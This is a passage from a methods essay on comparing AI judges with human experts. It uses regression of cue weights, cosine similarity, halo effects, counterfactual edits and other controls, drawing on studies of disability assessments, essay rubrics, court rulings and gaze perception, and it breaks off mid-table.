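Participants had a median of six conversations each, far too few to estimate the weights in any one person's captured policy. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated only 0.02 on average, even though the participants did differ in stable ways.

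### Clinicians and models on disability support

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, had clinicians and language models make the same judgements. In Poland, disability boards decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care because of a severely limited ability to live independently. A positive decision can bring the family substantial support. The regulations refer to meeting "basic life needs" without help, but assessors, who sometimes have less than ten minutes per case, must decide what those needs are.

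The 35 clinicians (18 physicians and 17 psychologists) each read ten fictional case descriptions of people with autism, ADHD, dyslexia or similar conditions. They believed the cases were real. For each case, they rated functioning from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good) and answered yes or no to the care question. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged both versions of every case three times each.

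The versions differed in details that should not matter. In some cases, the researchers changed the order of the information, either grouping the person's difficulties together or spreading them among the strengths. In others, they attached a photograph showing either a negative expression or a neutral or positive one. Neither change significantly affected the ratings of functioning or the support decisions, for clinicians or models.

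Ratings of functioning also had no significant association with support decisions in either group, which Wodziński and colleagues read as inconsistency. On average, psychologists answered yes in 5.35 cases, physicians in 3.67 and models in 3.57, although physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly. In interviews, most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs among basic needs. Most physicians meant bodily needs and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking, and most models gave similar definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did list communication needs, but this broader criterion made no visible difference to how often it answered yes.

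The models scored 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, while the clinicians scored 29. The scores were not associated with the decisions. A questionnaire written for people may measure little in a model except its training to sound modest.

### What the null results can bear

The lack of association between functioning and support is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds. Wodziński and colleagues seem to have compared each judge's ratings with that judge's total number of yes answers. This tests whether judges who rate people as more impaired also grant more support, but not whether each judge grants support to the people she considers most impaired. Two physicians could each grant support to the three people they rated lowest, with one using the bottom of the scale and the other the middle. Both would be consistent,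 yet the comparison would show no association. The right test compares each judge's ratings with her own decisions case by case, and the study's data should allow it.

The samples are also too small to rule out a real association. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.33 for the 35 clinicians and from −0.75 to 0.75 for the seven models. Running each model three times shows how stable its answers are, but the sample is still seven models.

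The same caution applies to the photographs and the order of information. Wodziński and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulations may have been too subtle and the samples too small. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions, since some readers may give most weight to the difficulties they read about early on and others to the strengths they read last. So the study suggests that these details had no large, uniform effect, but it gives little reason to think that clinicians or models are immune to irrelevant details.

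Some of the positive findings are also weak. The difference in support between physicians and psychologists has a p-value of .036, which is above the stricter threshold of .025 that the researchers seem to have set for comparisons between groups. The difference between models and psychologists has a p-value of .003, but this is inconsistent with the 21 sets of model answers they list. With 21 sets, their test statistic would be almost exactly what chance predicts. The p-value is consistent with 42 sets, as if each run were counted twice, once for each version of the cases.

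The interviews are probably the most useful part because they offer a believable reason why two professions could read the same case, agree about the person's functioning and reach different decisions. To support this explanation, the researchers would need to show that, within each profession as well, clinicians with broader definitions said yes more often.

### Conventions that never reach the rubric

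Experts can also depart from a written rubric on purpose, because they were trained in how to read it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found likely examples when they compared AI judges with human raters on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They tested three language models and two "decision models", which choose among permitted answers without writing reasons.

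One rubric for grammar in essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 had levels that differed mainly in words like "many", "some" and "minimal" errors. Trained raters matched one another on about half the essays. The language models and one decision model, Jev, matched the raters on at most 19% and scored the essays one to two levels too low on average. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters had learned what counts as "some errors" for a learner of that age. The models came much closer to the raters on cohesion, where the levels include things a reader can point to, such as transitional words.

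The same wording can also mean different things in different collections. Human raters used the same description of an "interesting" reply for two sets of chat conversations. The AI judges' scores were close to the raters' average on the first set but about one level too low on the second, where the raters had given top marks far more often. Raising every AI score on the second set by one level increased exact agreement with the raters from at most 27% to at least 70%.

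Raters sometimes follow conventions that contradict a criterion's wording. For one criterion, raters judged whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact. In 18 cases no fact was supplied, and the raters marked all 18 replies as meeting the criterion. Jev marked 16 of them as failing, which is arguably the more literal reading.

Rao and Callison-Burch inferred these conventions from the errors, so they call their account exploratory. The models might instead share a tendency to avoid top marks, or have picked up similar habits in training. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, is an awkward exception, because it read the same essay rubric without any examples and agreed with the raters, across all the essay criteria, almost as often as they agreed with one another. A good test would be to give the rubric to untrained human readers. If they also scored the essays too low, the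 rubric is probably missing something that the raters knew.

Rubrics for social behaviour are full of words like "limited". Whether a child makes "limited" eye contact depends on the child's age and on which children the coder has seen before. Experts' conventions for using such words may partly explain why labelled examples helped GPT-4.1 in Shi and Choo's study, since a definition alone could not show how often experts use each label.

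### What a model should match

"Agreeing with experts" can therefore mean following their stated criteria, reproducing the policy captured from their judgements, or predicting the real outcome they are judging, and a model can do one of these without doing the others.

The stated criteria are the natural target for a model when the written rule has its own authority, as a law or a diagnostic manual does. Anyone can read them and object to them. But a model that follows them also reproduces their gaps, and may misinterpret a phrase such as "some errors" for every child it assesses.

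A captured policy can include conventions that experts never wrote down, if someone has measured the relevant cues, but it also includes the experts' biases. Weller and Barkett estimated a bank's policy from old credit decisions and found relative weights of 0.16 on personal status and sex and 0.13 on being a foreign worker, close to the 0.17 on length of employment. A model that matched this policy would reproduce whatever discrimination it contained. The pathologists disagreed so much that they may have used three different policies, in which case the majority label might not match any one pathologist's policy.

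A model judged by whether it matches the real outcome could be better than the experts it learned from. Even a simple formula sometimes is. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements predicts the outcome better than the clinician does. The formula always gives the same answer to the same case, so it removes the clinician's inconsistency, but it loses any valid insight it can't express. It predicts better when removing the inconsistency improves accuracy more than losing the insight reduces it.

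For joint attention, the outcome might be the child's language two years later. Researchers would have to wait for it, and any therapy after the assessment would change it. A rating that predicts language well also may not accurately describe what the child and parent were doing in the video.

Outcomes cannot settle some judgements. Following the people in the Polish cases for ten years would show who could dress and cook alone and who had friends, but not whether having someone to talk to is a basic life need. That is for lawmakers or the boards to decide, and training a model on physicians' past verdicts would build in the physicians' answer by default.

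## Estimating a model's cue weights from its verdicts

Once someone has chosen the policy a model should match, policy capturing can show how closely it does. The method is a regression that psychologists use on human judges. It works on any judge that gives enough verdicts, and a model can rate thousands of cases without tiring or remembering earlier ones.

### Comparing two sets of weights

To compare a model with a pathologist, a researcher first codes every clip for the same cues, such as whether the child looked at the parent, did something with the toy or used their voice. The pathologist and the model then rate all the clips, and the model should rate each one several times because its answers vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that at a fairly random setting, 13.6% of single verdicts would change on a second run on average, and 28% of the questions were unstable enough to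 need 15 or more runs.

The researcher fits the same regression to both judges, with the cues rescaled to the same spread. This gives the expert's weights, $e_i$, and the model's weights, $m_i$. Cosine similarity measures how far the two sets have the same proportions:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum e_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum m_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the proportions are identical, 0 when the two sets are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In an invented example, the expert relies mostly on gaze and the model mostly on voice:

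| Cue | Expert's weight | Model's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Action | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Voice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.41. The squares of each judge's weights add up to 0.77, so the cosine is 0.41 / 0.77, or about 0.53.

That score shows less agreement than it seems to, because the cosine can't be negative when every cue counts in the child's favour. A model that gave the three cues equal weight would score 0.86 against this expert, and one that used only voice would score 0.23. With dozens of cues, some counting for the child and some against, random weights would usually score near 0.

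The cosine also leaves out the intercept, so it doesn't measure the judge's leniency. A model could weigh the cues exactly as the pathologist does, rate every child one level lower and still have a cosine of 1. Differences in leniency can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

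Noisy weights push the cosine towards 0, so a low value might only mean that there were too few verdicts. Researchers can check this by splitting one judge's verdicts in half and estimating the weights from each half. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgeProfile* for models choosing between pairs of chatbot answers. Each model's two sets of weights agreed closely (0.91 to 0.99, after a correction for the smaller samples). Weights from different models correlated only 0.61 on average, so the models did have different priorities.

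### Court rulings and loan applications

Weller and Barkett compared models with a court and a bank. The models judged structured profiles of legal cases and loan applicants, not social behaviour, so the results show how the method works and how differently models can weigh the same facts, but not how they weigh a person's glance against what the person says.

The court data were 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. Each case was described by 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models decided the same cases. The cosine similarity between a model's cue weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor general ability predicted which models came closest. Models with higher cosines also reached the court's verdict more often.

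Weller and Barkett then told the models which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. GPT-5.4-nano rose to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. Eight of the ten models improved, but only three gains were statistically significant, partly because the best models had little room to improve. In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 at least as much, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to about 0.50.

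Even a model with a perfect cosine here would match only part of what the court did. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression fitted to the court's verdicts ranks them correctly 71% of the time, so much of the court's reasoning must lie outside the 45 cues or in how they combine.

On the credit decisions, stating the past weights barely helped. Five models began with cosines between −0.25 and 0.06, and all rose by between 0.01 and 0.24, but none got above 0.21. The applicants' details predicted the models' decisions much better than they predicted the bank's, so the models were following consistent rules that differed from the bank's rather than answering at random.

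After the instruction, the models put more weight on the applicant's checking account and the loan's length and size, as the bank had. They did not put more on sex and marital status, and four of the five put less on being a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted a discriminatory policy, but acknowledge that the models may be bad at the task. The models' accuracy was between 44% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The weights in this part of the analysis also have no sign, so a model could give the loan's length as much weight as the bank did but push the decision the other way. This might be why the cosines stayed so low.

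The credit results also show that the cosine doesn't reflect how often a model approves applicants. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but both had cosines within 0.04 of zero and were right about half the time.

Writing an expert's priorities into a prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model will adopt them, even if agreement improves. Cao and colleagues gave four models a rubric naming the six most important qualities for matching a set of reference choices. Agreement with those choices improved for all four models, and for three of them the weights also moved towards the target. For Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the target weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

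### Whether a verdict follows from the sub-scores

A related test needs no expert verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four models to compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They regressed each model's overall verdicts on its sub-scores for the five criteria. The $R^2$, which they call schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the sub-scores explain. They also tried a formula with squares and products of the sub-scores and kept the higher $R^2$.

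| Model | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) also gives the range from 0.10 to 0.74 and attributes the unexplained part to influences outside the rubric.

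A hidden heuristic could lower the score, but so could noise or the prompt's own instructions. Some of the unexplained variation may be randomness that repeated runs would average out. The software added more noise by recording "no preference" when it could not extract an answer. The prompt also told the models to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand. A model that followed this instruction, giving more weight to style in a poem and to correctness in a proof, would fit a single set of weights badly and appear to be ignoring the rubric.

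High schematic adherence can be just as misleading because of the halo effect, in which a general impression affects the ratings of separate qualities. Suppose a model rates a clip highly because the parent sounds cheerful. It gives the child 4 out of 5 for gaze, action, voice and overall. Other clips get different numbers, but each clip's four scores still match. The sub-scores then predict the verdict perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, even though the child's gaze did not influence any of the scores.

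Feuer and colleagues' own data suggest this is a risk. The models gave all six scores in one response, and for most pairs of criteria, the rankings they produced correlated above 0.93. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the marking of language learners' writing. When models gave only an overall score, it correlated strongly with human scores for particular criteria, sometimes more strongly than the models' direct scores for those criteria did. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since good writers tend to be good at several things.

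Sunkavalli tried to separate the two by measuring how the sub-scores correlated after controlling for essay quality and judge harshness. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved it for a group of cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human raters had the problem too, and in a comparison on the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two humans.

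Cue codes for a joint attention rubric are safest when they come from a source other than the judge. Shi and Choo's descriptions would work, because one model wrote them, people corrected them, and a different model gave the ratings.

### Seeing a cue and being moved by it

A weight near zero could mean that the model didn't detect the cue, or that it detected the cue but didn't use it. To separate these, Cao and colleagues asked 21 models for an overall choice between answers and also asked about 87 qualities of each answer, one at a time. After they excluded two models that strongly favoured one position, pairs of models agreed on 92% of the individual qualities when they chose the same answer, and on 86% when they chose different ones. Since models agreed on most qualities even when their choices differed, much of the disagreement probably came from how they weighted those qualities.

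Agreement was lower than average on two of the qualities with the largest weights. When two models chose different answers, they agreed only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66% about which had the more correct final answer, where chance would give 50%. Seven people who judged 23 of the pairs agreed on 92% of the individual qualities but only 62% of the overall choices. This resembles what Shi and Choo proposed about the pathologists, although these were qualities of written answers, and the researchers had picked most of the pairs because models disagreed about them.

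Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested the distinction more directly in October 2026 with 500 written scenarios. In a typical one, two sources disagree about a fact. One source's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight and the other's four times out of eight. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which version of the fact had more support. They then swapped the two records and asked again. The first question measures cue availability and the second measures cue influence. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

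| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could almost always identify the better source, but the effect of source quality on their choices ranged from none to decisive. GPT-5.4's choices depended little on the record but strongly on whether the reports came from independent evidence. The order of the text also affected some models' choices, though it should not matter.

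Because the two sources were matched in other respects and GPT-6 Sol had to choose one, even a slight preference for the better record, applied every time, would reverse every choice and produce its 100 points. The result therefore doesn't show that the model gives a source's record enormous weight. The zero is more informative, because the record made no difference even when there was little else to go on.

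The researchers also tried to increase the influence of the record in three Qwen models. Adding a written principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the facts raised the effect from about 25 to 64 points in one model and from 18 to 65 in another, but it stayed below 1 in the third, which was smaller. The scenarios concern conflicting reports rather than social behaviour, but a rubric has the same problem if it lists eye contact as something to note without specifying how it should affect the rating.

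### What the weights can hide

Correlated cues make weights imprecise. If the cues and verdicts all have the same spread, the standard error of one cue's weight is approximately

$$SE_i = \sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{(n - k - 1)(1 - r_i^2)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $k$ is the number of cues and $r_i^2$ is the share of the variation in cue $i$ that the other cues predict. With 100 clips, three unrelated cues and an $R^2$ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07, so a weight is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. Head and eye direction in the earlier example, where they agreed in 90 of 100 clips, correlate at 0.8. That raises the uncertainty to about 0.24, and it would take nearly three times as many clips to bring it back down. Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which steadies the estimates by shrinking them. It also tends to divide the weight between correlated cues, so a judge who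 used only the eyes would appear to use the head as well.

An uncoded cue can distort the estimated weights of coded cues that correlate with it. Suppose children tend to smile when they look at a parent, and gaze is coded but smiling is not. An expert who judges entirely by smiles will appear to judge by gaze, and a model that does judge by gaze will appear to share the expert's policy.

Two judges can also have equal weights but combine the cues differently. In the previous section's example, the judge who required both cues and the judge who accepted either got the same weights, so their cosine is 1. If the regression also includes the product of the two cues, with each cue coded as 0 or 1, the weights on the two cues and their product are 0, 0 and 1 for the first judge and 1, 1 and −1 for the second, and the cosine drops to −0.58. But the number of products grows quickly with the number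 of cues. Weller and Barkett's 45 cues form 990 pairs, almost as many as there were rulings.

Errors in the cue codes can make judges look more alike than they are. Suppose that in the invented example above, the cues are unrelated, half the clips contain a look at the parent, and the software coding gaze is right only 60% of the time. If its errors are random, both judges' estimated gaze weights shrink to a fifth of their true values. The cosine then rises from 0.53 to 0.76, because gaze, the cue on which the expert and model differ, now contributes much less to it.

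Systematic errors have effects that are harder to predict, especially if the coder and the judge make the same ones. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues in the court cases and was also the model closest to the court. Grok 4.1 Fast coded none of the cues and was only 0.002 behind, so a shared way of reading cases is unlikely to fully explain GPT-5.4-mini's result. It would still be better to have people code a sample and see whether the weights change.

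The number of cases needed varies. When Cao and colleagues used expert-style reference labels to fit new weights for nine models, the gains in agreement levelled off after 128 to 256 labels on the three datasets they tested. Getting the weights right is harder than predicting verdicts, so this range is closer to a minimum. Clips from one family also add less information than clips from different families, as with Shi and Choo's segments.

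Estimated weights may also stop applying when the model is updated. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points on average. The newer version scored more harshly, but a researcher would have to estimate the weights again to know whether they had changed too.

### Ratings of teaching

Researchers have done parts of this analysis on teaching, a kind of social behaviour. In the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), trained observers rate interactions between teachers and pupils, for example on how well the teacher's feedback helps pupils think.

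*The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) describes software that codes transcripts of mathematics lessons for features such as teachers building on what pupils say. All the coded features correlated with observers' ratings of the lessons, but each correlation comes from a separate regression, so we can't tell which features mattered once the others were taken into account. The coding was also imperfect, scoring 0.69 for detecting teachers who built on pupils' ideas and 0.50 for questions that focused pupils' thinking, where 1 is perfect. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) came closer to policy capturing. A language model scored each utterance on CLASS's indicators, and a linear regression related those scores to the rating of the whole lesson.

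Both studies relate cues to human ratings. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) instead studied what drives a model's ratings. They had models rate the quality of feedback in 15-minute segments of the same collection of lessons, then deleted sentences to see how the ratings changed. Deleting sentences chosen by a statistical method that estimates each sentence's contribution to the score generally changed the rating more than deleting sentences that language models had picked out as influential. This identifies important sentences but not a general policy, such as how much credit a model gives for a probing question compared with simple praise.

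A researcher could use the same lessons for a full comparison by coding the teachers' and pupils' talk, regressing the observers' ratings and a model's ratings on the same features, and comparing the weights. The collection has only one observer's rating of feedback for each segment, so it would be hard to tell a shared standard from one observer's habits. The observers could also see faces and hear tones of voice that the transcripts leave out, and any weight they gave to those would end up in the error term or be wrongly attributed to features of the talk.

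## Changing what the model sees

Regression weights can mislead when cues occur together or when nobody has coded one of them. An experiment avoids both problems. The researcher changes only a child's glance at the parent, then asks the model to judge the clip again. If the child also smiles, the smile is the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between the verdicts, even if nobody coded it.

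Cue influence is then the average difference across pairs of clips:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(J_i^{\text{with}} - J_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and the two $J$s are the verdicts on pair $i$ with and without the cue. Zhang, Jiang and Lu ran an experiment of this kind when they swapped two sources' track records. Changing a cue is easy in text, where a researcher can retype a number, but in pictures of people it takes careful filming or editing.

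### Heads against eyes

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, staged conflicts between head and eye direction, which are rare in ordinary footage. They took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two to four objects on it, then asked models which object he was looking at. In the natural photos, he held his head however he liked. In the congruent photos, his head and eyes pointed at the same object. For the incongruent photos, he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to each of the other objects in turn. A congruent photo and the incongruent ones from the same pose therefore differ only in where his eyes point.

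The five main models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-30B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. Each gave 21,760 answers, one for each photo under each of 16 prompts. Every prompt listed the objects as lettered options, with instructions to answer directly with the letter and no requirement to report intermediate reasoning. The results therefore apply to quick answers, and newer models or longer reasoning might do better. Zhang and colleagues also tried two systems with special gaze functions, GazeLLE and Moondream2.

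The table gives accuracy on the natural photos, then two results from the photos with controlled heads:

| Judge | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | Chose the head's object over the eyes' | Answers shifted with the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (pilot photos) | 94% | 88% | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% | yes | no |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% | no | yes |
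| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% | yes | no |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62% | 43% | 30% | no | yes |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 64% | 43% | 29% | no | yes |
| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% | yes | no |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% | yes | yes |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% | | |

The first of four tests measured accuracy, and the five main models did only somewhat better than guessing. The 59 people did far better, but they saw 900 pilot photos of two women, none of which was posed to make the head and eyes point in different directions. It is unknown how much the incongruent photos would mislead people.

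The second test looked for head bias in four ways. GPT-5.2 showed it in all of them:

- In incongruent photos with at least three objects, it chose the head's object more often than the eyes' object. Among answers that named one of the two, 62% went to the head's object when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together.
- In 58% of the sets of photos that differed only in the eyes, it gave the same answer to every photo. Chance would produce about 20%.
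- It was right on 45% of the congruent photos and 28% of the incongruent ones.
- Its errors grew as the eyes moved further from where the head pointed.

The other four models gave similar results on the last three measures. On the first, Qwen3 also favoured the head, choosing it 57% of the time, while GLM was close to an even split and GPT-4o and InternLM showed no preference for the head. Zhang and colleagues had decided to call a model head-biased if at least three of the four results were positive, so all five qualified.

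The third test checked whether a biased model still took some account of the eyes, by measuring whether its answers moved away from the head's object as the eyes did. Answers from GPT-4o, InternLM and GLM moved this way, but Qwen3's did not. GPT-5.2 showed the effect when the objects were far apart, but averaged over all spacings the effect had a p-value of 0.054, so Zhang and colleagues classed the model as ignoring the eyes. A p-value so close to the threshold is weak support for that classification. Like people, and unlike the other four models, GPT-5.2 also made larger errors when the camera was at the side, where differences between eye positions are harder to see. This could mean that GPT-5.2 uses the eyes a little, or only that it is bad at judging directions from the side.

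In the fourth test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model reads both cues accurately and then picks one at random. If so, it should choose the head's object equally often whether the eyes are on the next object or two objects away. GPT-4o chose it less often when the eyes were further away, which suggests that it uses the eyes coarsely rather than choosing between the cues at random. InternLM showed this pattern only when there were three objects. The other three models showed neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 use only the head, that GPT-4o and InternLM use mainly the head, and that GLM's method is unclear.

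Head direction affects these models' answers more than eye direction does, but neither cue explains most of their answers. A judge that followed only the head would be right on every congruent photo, where the head and eyes point at the same object, and wrong on every incongruent one. GPT-5.2 was right on 45% of congruent photos and 28% of incongruent ones, when guessing would give very roughly a third of each. In half the sets where it stuck to one answer, that answer was not the object the head pointed at.

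### Training data or architecture

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The models can probably find the objects, because a small VLM that helped annotate the photos located the wrong one only 25 times in 8,000. Low resolution can't be the whole problem, because people did well with images of the same size, and GPT-5.2 did no better on a sample of photos when the images were larger. Among the pilot models, neither model size nor release date predicted accuracy.

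Some prompts included instructions to focus on the eyes, and others included instructions to find the face, find the eyes and trace the line of sight. These instructions made no significant difference except for InternLM, where the difference was 0.8 points. A rubric with an instruction to code eye gaze may have just as little effect if the model can't judge gaze direction from the eyes.

That left the training data as the main suspect. Zhang and colleagues think that images with clear eyes are rare in it, and that the head and eyes nearly always agree. To test this, they trained GazeLLE further on 70% of their own photos, including the pilot ones, and tested it on another 20%:

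| Photos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 65% | 77% |
| Congruent | 63% | 70% |
| Incongruent | 16% | 34% |

The same architecture relied less on the head once it had suitable examples, so the architecture did not make that reliance unavoidable. But 34% is only a little better than guessing, and the training and test photos show the same three people in the same rooms, so the improvement might not carry over to new faces. GazeLLE is also a gaze detector, which marks a point in the image, rather than a VLM. The result therefore makes the data explanation more plausible for GPT-5.2 but does not test it on that model. Zhang and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

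### Young children on video

A man at a table is a long way from a toddler on a playroom floor. Huynh and colleagues published a more realistic test in November 2026, although they left the footage as it was. Their benchmark, NEST, has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each, from YouTube, child development studies and a parent-coaching programme. The next table compares people with the best model on each type of question, then gives the best score any model got from the question alone, without the video:

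| Question | People | Best model | Best model, no video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, setting and main activity (average) | 82% | 89% | 55% |
| What the two people are looking at | 89% | 92% | 48% |
| Whether they are looking at each other, the same object or neither | 93% | 62% | 55% |
| What someone did at a given time | 95% | 67% | 37% |
| Whether someone reacted | 79% | 76% | 64% |
| Why someone reacted | 86% | 77% | 61% |
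| How someone responded | 94% | 60% | 52% |

The human scores come from five expert raters who already knew the question types, and the score for shared attention is based on only 59 questions. Even so, the 31-point gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

In the second and third rows, the best model is better than people at naming what two people are looking at but far worse at telling whether they share attention at all. These results are compatible because the naming question already implies that the two are looking at the same thing. A model can answer it by finding a likely object, such as the toy in the middle of the picture, which is easier than judging whether attention is shared.

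The 62% may be less impressive than it looks. Keye-VL scored 56% on shared attention with the video and 55% without it. Huynh and colleagues selected most of the clips because gaze-tracking software detected two people looking at each other or at the same place, so one of those answers is probably much more common than "neither". A model that always picked the most common answer could score quite well without the video.

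The best score on this question, 65%, came from GazeLLE, a gaze detector that Zhang and colleagues found to rely on head direction. In ordinary footage, head direction usually gives the right answer, so a score on NEST can't show whether a model uses the eyes.

Huynh and colleagues suspect that models did worst on the briefest actions because they received too few frames of them. When asked to describe a clip freely, models also left out most of the interaction. GPT-5 mini covered 44% of the details in the annotators' descriptions, and no other model covered more than 22%. Two experts who checked a sample gave slightly higher figures, 50% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Qwen3.5-27B. If a second model judged joint attention from descriptions like these, it would have no information about many of the cues. Shi and Choo's fixed headings for gaze, action and vocalisation may partly fix this.

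### Taking away the picture or the sound

The simplest control for a model that judges social behaviour is to remove the video, as in the no-video column of the table. If the score barely falls, the model was mostly relying on other information.

On NEST, the models scored 32 points lower on average without the video, and 28 points lower with a transcript of the speech in its place. Adding the transcript to the video raised scores by only about one point. Huynh and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is visual and nonverbal. This is partly by design, because the annotators worked from silent video and recorded only what they could see. Sound may still matter for joint attention, since a child may share interest by talking.

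*SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) found a different balance on 943 questions about filmed interactions, mostly conversations between adults. A text-only model that read the transcript scored 65%. LongVA, which uses the same language model but also receives the video, scored 65% too, so the pictures added almost nothing once it had the words. Without the transcript, LongVA fell to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 82% to 79% when the transcript was removed, so it could answer most of the questions from the pictures alone.

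When two channels carry the same information, removing either one may not change a model's rating, even if the model uses them. If a child points at a train and shouts "Look, train!", a model may rate the clip Strong both with the sound off and with the picture off. To find out whether the model uses either channel, the researcher has to remove both and see whether the rating falls.

The other problem is that a model may guess differently without the video. Qwen3.5-27B scored 26% on shared attention without the video, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random, and 62% with it. The 36-point gain could have come from following gaze in the video, or from answering "neither" when no people were visible and "the same object" when there were two people and a toy.

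### The wrong video

Mathur and colleagues tested models that grade written descriptions of social scenes by pairing the descriptions with unrelated videos, so the models still received visual input. Each model rated six aspects of a description from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. A model that compares the description with the video should give these mismatched pairs totals close to 6.

The judges gave lower scores when they were shown the wrong video. For full descriptions of a scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten models average totals of 13 to 30 with the right video and 7 to 10 with the wrong one. With the wrong video, InternVL3-78B gave totals of 7 to 9, and the smaller InternVL3-8B gave totals of 10 to 14.

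With the wrong video, Gemini gave sub-scores of 1 for nearly everything about the content, but for nine of the ten models it still gave more than 4 for following the prompt. This is defensible, since a description can have the right headings and be about the wrong people. But part of the total therefore reflects the form of the answer and doesn't depend on the video. Researchers who adopt a total score should run this check on each part of it.

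The check is also easy to pass. InternVL3-8B could tell a right video from a wrong one, but with the right video it gave nine of the ten models at least 26 out of 30, which left little room to separate good descriptions from excellent ones. Human raters gave those nine between 22 and 26. A judge also doesn't need to understand social behaviour to notice that a description mentions a kitchen when the video shows a car.

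A harder version for joint attention would pair each description with another segment of the same recording. The child, parent, room and toy would be the same, but the child would look up in only one of the segments. A judge that gave the description full marks with both segments would not be checking the child's gaze.

### Turning the scale upside down

The rubric is part of what the model sees, so it needs a control too. If 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor, a researcher can swap the numbers so that 1 means excellent, leaving the criteria as they were. A judge that goes by the meaning should give the same verdict with a different number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tried this in November 2026 with seven models that rated written answers and summaries. They converted each reversed score back to the normal scale:

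$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score $s$ converts to $6 - s$, so a 1 becomes a 5. The simplest measure is how often the converted score matches the score on the normal scale. But models also change their scores when the rubric stays the same, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric twice and subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between the two normal runs.

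For ratings of summaries, this changed the picture considerably:

| | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
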